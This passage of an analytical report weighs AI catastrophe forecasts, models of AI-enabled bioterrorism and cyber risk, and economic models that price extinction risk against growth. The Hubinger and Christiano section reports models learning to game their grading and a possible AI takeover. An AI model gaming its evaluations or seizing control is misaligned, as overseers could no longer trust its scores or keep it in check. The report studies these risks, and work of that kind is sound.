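| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
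| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

Many forecasters doubted that new drugs would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty instead.

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. At 5% growth, incomes double in about 14 years, rather than the 35 years it takes at 2%. Developing economies would gain much less, with growth staying near 6%. Some respondents feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer ones of the usual way out of poverty.

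But forecasters expected people to be only slightly more satisfied with their lives by 2040. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the speed of progress. Forecasters pointed out that the financial crisis and the pandemic had barely changed the average. These forecasts are a reason to doubt that faster growth would make people much happier. They don't justify dismissing the health benefits, because the average covers only people who are alive to answer and so misses most of the value of preventing a death.

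### Both sides in expected deaths

The median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 4 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow. The catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and by 2050 there will be some 9.5 billion people, so the extra risk comes to at least

0.04 × 0.1 × 9.5 billion = 38 million

expected deaths, or about 1.6 million a year over 24 years. On the other side, rapid progress would prevent about 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases by 2050.

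The two annual figures are similar, but the totals to 2050 are not, because the disease benefit reaches 1.15 million lives a year only at the end of the period. If it grows steadily from zero, it adds up to about 14 million lives by 2050, little more than a third of the expected deaths from catastrophe. From 2050 to 2100, the benefit is larger. The extra risk grows by another 4 percentage points, which for 10 billion people means 40 million expected deaths, while preventing 1.15 million deaths a year would save about 58 million people. By 2100, the totals are 78 million expected deaths and roughly 71 million lives saved, and these estimates are too rough to show which is larger.

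These sums are only an illustration. The 38 million figure is based on a catastrophe killing exactly a tenth of humanity. If it typically killed 30%, the figure would be 114 million. The forecasts are also medians, but calculating expected harm requires the mean risk, which is probably higher. Even the 4-point difference is approximate, because the median expert under slow progress may not be the median expert under rapid progress.

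The comparison also leaves out most of the benefits. If some 350 million Americans each lived ten years longer, they would gain 3.5 billion years of life. If each of the 78 million expected deaths took away 40 years, the loss would be about 3.1 billion. The gain in one country could therefore exceed the loss from the whole extra risk, although many of the added years would come after 2100. The comparison omits some harms as well. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Economists who weigh this trade-off have to put a value on such outcomes or leave them out.

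A government also cannot simply choose one of the two scenarios. A policy that made rapid progress 10 percentage points less likely would avoid about 3.8 million of the 38 million expected deaths, but would also give up a tenth of the benefits. Better safeguards might reduce the risk within the rapid scenario. Cutting it from 5% to 4% would avoid 9.5 million expected deaths by 2050 and might give up little of the medical progress. If anyone knows how to reduce that risk, doing so seems a better goal than changing the speed of progress alone.

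### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously in writing, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from swaying the rest. Repeating the questions lets people correct misunderstandings, though it may also push them toward the majority.

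*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method in three rounds between September and November 2025, and its organizers published the results in June 2026. For each of 24 AI risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

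If nothing changed, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

With pragmatic efforts, the chance for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

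The organizers warn that the outcomes of the 18 risks are probably correlated, and their categories overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. It would therefore be wrong to combine the risks as if they were independent, which would give a chance of at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, of some catastrophe by 2030.

Even a single 10% estimate is more than 100 times the 0.08% that LEAP's median expert gave for 2030 under slow progress. Most of that gap exists because the two panels meant different things by "catastrophe".

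### What counts as a catastrophe

The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the organizers work, described the result as at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Any one of the three would count as a catastrophe. At $14.2 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is about 140 times lower than the threshold for deaths. LEAP's definition of a catastrophe, by contrast, requires more than 800 million deaths.

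The severity scale describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", but sets the threshold at $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. Experts who relied on the description would have required a much larger loss than those who relied on the dollar figure. The organizers first set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after testers pointed out that some AI-related losses already exceeded that. They also acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

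Small losses to many people can also add up to a catastrophe. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes a panelist who objected to this at a lower level of the scale. If 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 a year lose a year's work to AI, the loss is well over $1 million, even if everyone else benefits. By the same arithmetic, 2 million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe. That would be serious, but few people would put it in the same category as a million deaths.

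The LEAP panel's estimates depend heavily on how the event is defined. The panel gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, but only 1% to 5% for one that kills a tenth of humanity. It also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened, would come by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance of the smaller event by 2031, which is within the range of the Delphi figures for the five worst risks. The match isn't exact, since 50 deaths is a much lower bar than a million, but it suggests that the two groups disagree far less than their headline figures imply.

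### Averages and panels

The Delphi study reports means, and LEAP reports medians. If eight experts give a risk 2% and two give it 55%, the median is 2% and the mean is 12.6%, so a mean of "at least 10%" doesn't imply that most of the experts would have said 10%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, so using different averages could explain a good part of the remaining gap.

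People who divide points among several boxes also tend to put some in every box. Spreading 100 points evenly over five levels puts 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest figures in the study. Every risk on the list got at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even after sensible precautions. That is hard to believe of AI exposing people to toxic content, so the lowest figures may result more from the design of the form than from the experts' beliefs.

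The choice of panelists probably raised the risk estimates further. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risks for at least two years, and some had nominated themselves. Each rated only the risks they knew well, which may be the ones they worry about most. The organizers acknowledge these problems but argue that generalists couldn't have told 24 technical risks apart, which seems right. The study is more useful for ranking risks than for estimating how likely any of them is.

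The Delphi study's higher percentage doesn't mean that its experts expected more deaths than LEAP's did. If a catastrophe in the study's top category killed 1 million people, the category's minimum, a 21.5% chance would mean 215,000 expected deaths by 2030. LEAP's 0.08% chance of an event that kills at least 830 million people means about 660,000. Both totals could be much higher, because either kind of catastrophe could kill far more people than its threshold.

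### Hubinger and Christiano

Some researchers who work directly on AI safety are much more worried than LEAP's median expert. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research on making AI systems do what people intend, at Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. The two judgements are compatible because the danger would come from later, more capable models. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026), the reason is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading.

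| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert | AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2050 | 1% (slow) to 5% (rapid) |
| LEAP, median expert | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi study, mean | 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | A decade | Above 10% |
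| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | "High" |

Different definitions can't explain why Hubinger's figure is higher than LEAP's, because extinction is worse than LEAP's catastrophe and should be less likely. A 10% chance of extinction means more than 800 million expected deaths, compared with about 48 million for LEAP's 5%. Christiano's statement is harder to compare because "high" could mean 10% or 60% depending on the listener, and a takeover might kill everyone or hardly anyone.

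Researchers like these know the systems better than most of LEAP's panel, and Hubinger can presumably see results that Anthropic hasn't published. But people who expect AI to be harmless rarely make a career of preventing its harms, and journalists rarely report a researcher's low estimate, so two alarming statements are weak evidence about what most safety researchers think. The researchers' reasons are more useful because other people can check whether models game their grading.

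LEAP's experts seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that in 2025 their median forecast for the best score on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2030 was 75%, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case. In the spring of 2026, experts expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

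These misses are a reason to give more weight to LEAP's rapid scenario. But as in the tournament, the speed of progress explains only part of the disagreement. If the median expert were certain of rapid progress, their estimate for 2050 would rise only from 1% to 5%. That is still well below Hubinger's figure, even though it is for a less extreme outcome.

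## From AI test results to expected harm: biological and cyber misuse

LEAP's forecasts combine every way AI could cause a catastrophe into a single number. A company deciding whether to release a new AI system usually has narrower evidence, such as the system's scores on tests of dangerous skills. Converting a score for, say, troubleshooting virology experiments into expected deaths requires an estimate of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the system than with existing tools such as a search engine. It also requires estimates of how many people would use that help to do harm, how often they would succeed, and how much damage would follow.

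*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses AI test results to estimate the expected harm from one narrow scenario. In this scenario, a person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Nobody has done this, so there is no base rate to start from.

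### Six factors

Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, multiplied six factors: the number of people with the money to try making a virus, the share who could make one in a laboratory, the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

The calculation compares today's risk with a scenario in which an AI system passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. These are Righetti's central values, with arrows where the AI scenario changes them:

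| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would succeed outside ideal conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per 1,000 years (the product) | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

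For graduates without AI help, for instance, the product is

20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.00000003 = 0.00156 per year.

The three groups together make 8.1 releases per 1,000 years without AI help and 56.8 with it. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. The published figures, which come from a simulation, are 0.15% and 1.05%.

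Righetti's tables label the third factor the share who "would still be caught or stopped", while the text defines it as the share who succeed. In the baseline, the tables' reading gives 0.18%, which is too close to the published result to rule it out. But in the AI scenario it gives 2.7%, far from the published result, so Righetti must have used the definition in the text. The value for people without a PhD also varies within the paper, from 26% to 50%.

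PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, even though graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1. In the AI scenario, graduates account for 60% of the risk. An AI system that helps novices a little can therefore add more risk than one that helps experts a lot.

Much of the increase comes from assumptions that the two tests wouldn't check. If AI changes only the share of graduates that the trial would measure, from 1% to 11%, the annual risk rises to 0.47%. The rest of the increase to 1.1% depends on AI also doubling the PhDs' success rate, helping people without a science degree, and making twice as many non-PhDs willing to try. The test of attack plans doesn't change any number in the table, because Righetti assumed that better planning would be offset by the lower average ability of the people who now got that far.

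### Where the factors came from

The number of people is the most reliable input because it comes from records of degrees and household wealth. When Righetti interviewed specialists about laboratory skill, some thought that even a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. Righetti settled on 20% for PhDs and 1% for graduates after comparing an earlier expert panel, a new survey, and error rates in other technical work, such as surgery.

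Skill also depends on persistence. Righetti estimated from past terrorist plots that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, and checked this against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. On the survey's figures, attackers who keep going for at least six months account for 85% of the graduates' chance of success. An AI system that only helps people that determined would add little risk, so a large increase requires a system that helps people succeed within their first few months.

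Righetti estimated the share who would succeed outside a laboratory from several reference classes. A database of terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 581 cases, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. Righetti also looked at 23 sophisticated robberies, five of which failed. Righetti then raised the estimates, because anyone capable of the laboratory work is probably more competent than the average criminal.

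The estimate of motive is the weakest input. Righetti thought about two people with science degrees in the past 30 years resembled someone who would try to start an epidemic, which implies roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Plots to assassinate US presidents are about ten times as common. Some survey answers were as high as 100 per million, but Righetti gave them little weight because they seemed unreasonable. That is probably right, since 100 per million would mean 2,000 graduates trying every year. But discounting those answers means that Righetti's judgement, more than the survey, determined the factor with the widest range.

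The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from multiplying three rough guesses, 40%, 50% and 80%, though their product is 16%. The estimate draws heavily on private conversations that Righetti didn't publish for security reasons. The death toll of 2.5 million comes from the record of natural epidemics.

### From 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000

Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Multiplying the central values gives 4,000 and 28,000, about twice as many. The figures probably differ because Righetti reports the median of the simulated results, while 2.5 million is a mean, raised by a few enormous epidemics.

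Expected harm requires the mean, so the published totals are probably too low. The 90% interval for deaths runs from about 150 to 35,000 a year without AI help, and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, intervals that wide imply a mean about four times the median, or some 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. (Multiplying the central values gives less than this because some of them, such as those for motive, are closer to medians than means.)

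Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and filled in their own values. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, with a range of 550 to 250,000 in the AI scenario. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's numbers before giving their own, so their agreement with those numbers is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same factor that didn't overlap.

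### Forecasts that depend on a test

The survey that Righetti used was part of a larger study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). (LLMs are large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate risks under different assumptions. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI had gained several new capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

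An AI system had already matched the virologists by the time the study came out, so the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk close to 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group about 2028, using a slightly broader definition of the event, the median was again 0.3%. The two groups may simply have had different views. It also seems likely that people who imagine an AI system passing a hard test assume it would be impressive in other ways too, and are less alarmed by the real system that passes.

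The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, but they estimated that safeguards would cut this to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk. Researchers can't check such a forecast against past epidemics, but they can test how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial of this kind and published it in early 2026. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial and a set of forecasts about it. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI systems from mid-2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

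In the group with AI, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial is therefore evidence against an uplift of 10 points from those systems, though it used different tasks from Righetti's scenario and gave people less time. It can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If the graduates' success rate rises by 7 points in Righetti's calculation and nothing else changes, the annual risk increases from 0.16% to 0.38%.

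The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters. Their median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in practice, although forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise. Both errors make sense if written tests don't measure part of what makes laboratory work hard, such as manual skill.

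Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold uplift would only about double their estimate, to 0.7%, presumably because skill is only one thing an attacker needs.

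They expected a success rate with AI of only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a new trial would be much better evidence than either the old result or these forecasts.

### SaferAI's cyber models

Computer crime provides far more data than bioterrorism, which makes it a better place to develop such methods. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a general procedure and applied it to cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure, which starts by choosing a scenario, defined by a type of attacker, a target and a method. The expected annual damage is then

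attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the four factors to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the damage is $60 million. It triples even though no factor rises by more than 60%. (These are invented numbers.)

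Analysts estimate the baseline from crime statistics and case studies that mostly predate widespread use of AI by criminals. They split the chance of success into steps, much as in a fault tree, and estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. This avoids treating the steps as independent. They then link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of problems from hacking contests, and BountyBench of real software flaws.

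Expert elicitation is used to link benchmarks to factors. An expert assumes that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, then estimates what each factor would be if criminals had full use of that system. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from test results to risk.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons, with superforecasters as moderators, and estimate again in private. The protocol resembles the Delphi method but includes a live discussion.

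To combine the second set of answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to get a distribution of annual damage. Because each repetition uses only one expert's ranges, one expert's pessimism about one factor isn't offset by another expert's optimism about a different factor.

### Language models as stand-in experts

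The procedure takes a lot of experts' time. One ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the estimates for the other eight scenarios while playing five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

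Human experts and a language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could do harder tasks, which makes no sense if that system can also do the easier ones.

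One of the humans also made a mistake, giving a value for criminals with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

According to the results, AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The expected damage *fell* for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was that the language model expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of how it expressed uncertainty. The simulation calculates the mean of a quantity roughly as

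(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

If the baseline damage has a best guess of $1 million and a range from 0 to $10 million, the mean is $2.3 million. If the language model raises the best guess to $1.2 million but narrows the range to between $0.8 million and $1.8 million, the mean falls to $1.2 million. The damage then appears to drop by almost half, even though the best guess went up by a fifth.

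Language models seem useful for writing a first draft of a risk model and for finding which factors deserve an expert's time. Murray and colleagues showed that the language models' estimates were fairly consistent across benchmarks, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. Five characters played by one language model are also likely to share its mistakes, which is the common-cause problem again. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

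### The attacks of autumn 2026

Less than a year later, AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least sevenfold, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

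The direction matches SaferAI's results, but the details fit less well. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. The rationale in the language model's output was that more attempts would increase the chance of getting caught and require more equipment. Attackers who are "faster, cheaper and more persistent" are presumably making more attempts, so the estimate for that factor now looks too low.

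A count of breaches can't settle this, because it depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed. It also leaves out the damage, which SaferAI measured in dollars. Attackers, defenders and AI systems all change at once, so it is hard to attribute a rise in crime to a particular level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues had expected this difficulty and thought it more promising to predict the results of uplift trials and publish the predictions before the results are known.

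### Do the numbers mean anything?

Critics say the evidence is too thin for such calculations. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on AI and biological threats and found that it was at an early stage and often speculative or limited in its methods. The laboratory trial supports part of this criticism, since systems that did very well on written virology questions gave novices no measurable help with the core tasks. Cybersecurity benchmarks have a similar weakness. For example, neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can trick people into revealing a password, so SaferAI's experts had to guess at that skill from scores on other tasks.

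Another objection is that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more precise than any of them. If each of six factors could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by

3^√6 ≈ 15

in either direction. The top of the range is then more than 200 times the bottom, about the same as in Righetti's interval for deaths. If one person's optimism or pessimism affects all six factors, the product could be off by 3⁶, or 729. A headline figure of 14,000 deaths conveys none of this.

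The best reply, as with forecasts of extinction, is that numbers make guesses easier to examine. Someone who doubts that AI would make more people want to start an epidemic can remove that assumption from Righetti's table, and the annual risk falls from 1.1% to 0.7%. Someone who thinks the risk is 100 times lower has to say which factors are wrong, and by how much. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage is much easier to prove false than a prediction of a "significant" increase. At least one critic seems to accept this reply, since Adam Swanda co-wrote both SaferAI's cyber models and a 2025 paper arguing that cyber tests don't capture real-world risk.

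Even a very wide range of estimates can be enough for some decisions. Righetti values the added deaths in the AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion, which would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety policy. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and removes half of the added risk would be worth paying for anywhere in that range. But this assumes that the AI system gives graduates the 10-point boost. If there is only a 10% chance that it does, the safeguard saves an average of $5 billion a year on the central estimate and $500 million on the lowest one, which is less than it costs. A larger trial with current AI systems would help to settle whether they give this boost, and would probably cost far less than the safeguard.

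## How economists and philosophers price AI catastrophe against growth and longer lives

A safeguard against one kind of misuse might cost a billion dollars a year. Some economists have asked how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and how large a risk the benefits could justify. They take a probability of extinction from a survey or assume one, rather than estimating it themselves, and then calculate the answers from how people value money and survival.

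The best-known models are by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. His 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. The economist Justin Wolfers notes in the newsletter Platypus Economics that Jones is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, but wrote this paper and an earlier one on growth before the move.

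### When to stop spending on safety

Jones treats society as one person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. Spending on safety should continue until one more dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of survival:

1 = (fall in risk per extra dollar) × (value of life)

Multiplying both sides by the amount spent, then dividing by consumption, gives

spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × (value of life / consumption)

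where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In a deliberately cautious example, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. A life is worth $10 million, which is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The answer is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or about $1,000 per person. Raising that by 1% would cost each person $10. It would cut the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size, or one in a million, which is also worth $10.

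Effectiveness presumably falls as spending rises, so Jones's full model replaces the fixed 0.01 with a curve. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP, every year for ten years:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
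| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending nothing is best when the risk is so small, or money reduces it so little, that even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. Under the baseline assumptions, this is true at a risk of 0.1%, so it would also be true at the 0.03% chance of extinction from AI by 2050 that the 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave.

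The baseline result doesn't seem to follow from its assumptions. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. But spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person, or about $27 million for each death prevented. Wolfers estimates that airbags cost about $1.2 million per life saved.

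The model apparently counts ten years of spending as if it were one, because it measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of income over the whole ten years. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and it becomes positive only at a risk of about 2.4%. The simulated average would also be much lower. The cautious example still works, but its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year for ten years.

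None of this shows that current spending is high enough. The assumption that halving the removable risk takes a year's GDP, about $29 trillion in the United States, is a guess, and it makes the first few billion dollars look almost useless. If a $20 billion program could cut a 1% risk to 0.99%, it would prevent 34,000 expected deaths among Americans alone, a benefit worth $340 billion. Jones's rule helps organize the question, but the answer depends mostly on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

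### A one-in-three chance of catastrophe

The spending model takes it for granted that people will build advanced AI. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), asks whether they should. In Wolfers's version of the problem, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. After 40 years people would be 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, times richer. The chance of a catastrophe by then is

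1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Whether this is a good bet depends on how much better life gets as people grow richer. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Other formulas have a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. Jones adjusts both kinds to fit the evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Taking *C* as consumption relative to today's, and death as zero:

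| Utility of a year of life | Today | 45 times richer | A 67% chance of the richer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: 6 + ln *C* | 6 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| With a ceiling: 7 − 1/*C* | 6 | 6.98 | 4.7 |

With logarithmic utility the gamble is slightly better than staying put. With the ceiling it is much worse, because even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. (Apart from the added 7, this is the formula that made losses unbounded in Weitzman's climate theorem.)

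In Jones's model, society can switch the AI off at any time. Running it for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6%. The gain exceeds the loss at first, but as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and survival matters more. They should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times consumption. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, and the total risk is 33%. If utility has a ceiling, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, more than the 10% gain, so the AI should stay off under either formula.

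These results assume that the economy doesn't grow without AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which in one case reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

Most economists' estimates of how people treat risk suggest a ceiling on how much wealth can improve a person's life. These estimates come from choices about ordinary sums of money, so nobody knows whether they hold for people 45 times richer than today. But the logarithmic formula, which has no ceiling, implies that everyone should accept a one-in-three chance of death for the sake of wealth, and few people would.

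### If AI also cures diseases

Jones's second model makes the choice permanent. Society either adopts AI, accepting a one-time risk of extinction, or never does. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The largest risks worth taking are:

| Utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% |
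| With a ceiling | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| With a ceiling that people approach sooner | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If there is a ceiling on how much wealth can improve people's lives, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people live. If 1% of people die each year and society discounts the future by another 1%, a person's remaining life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify an extinction risk of up to 25%.

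But halving the death rate means living to 200 instead of 100, which is far more than most experts expect. The median LEAP expert thought US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. By the same arithmetic, that gain would justify a risk of about 6%.

### The price of a year of life

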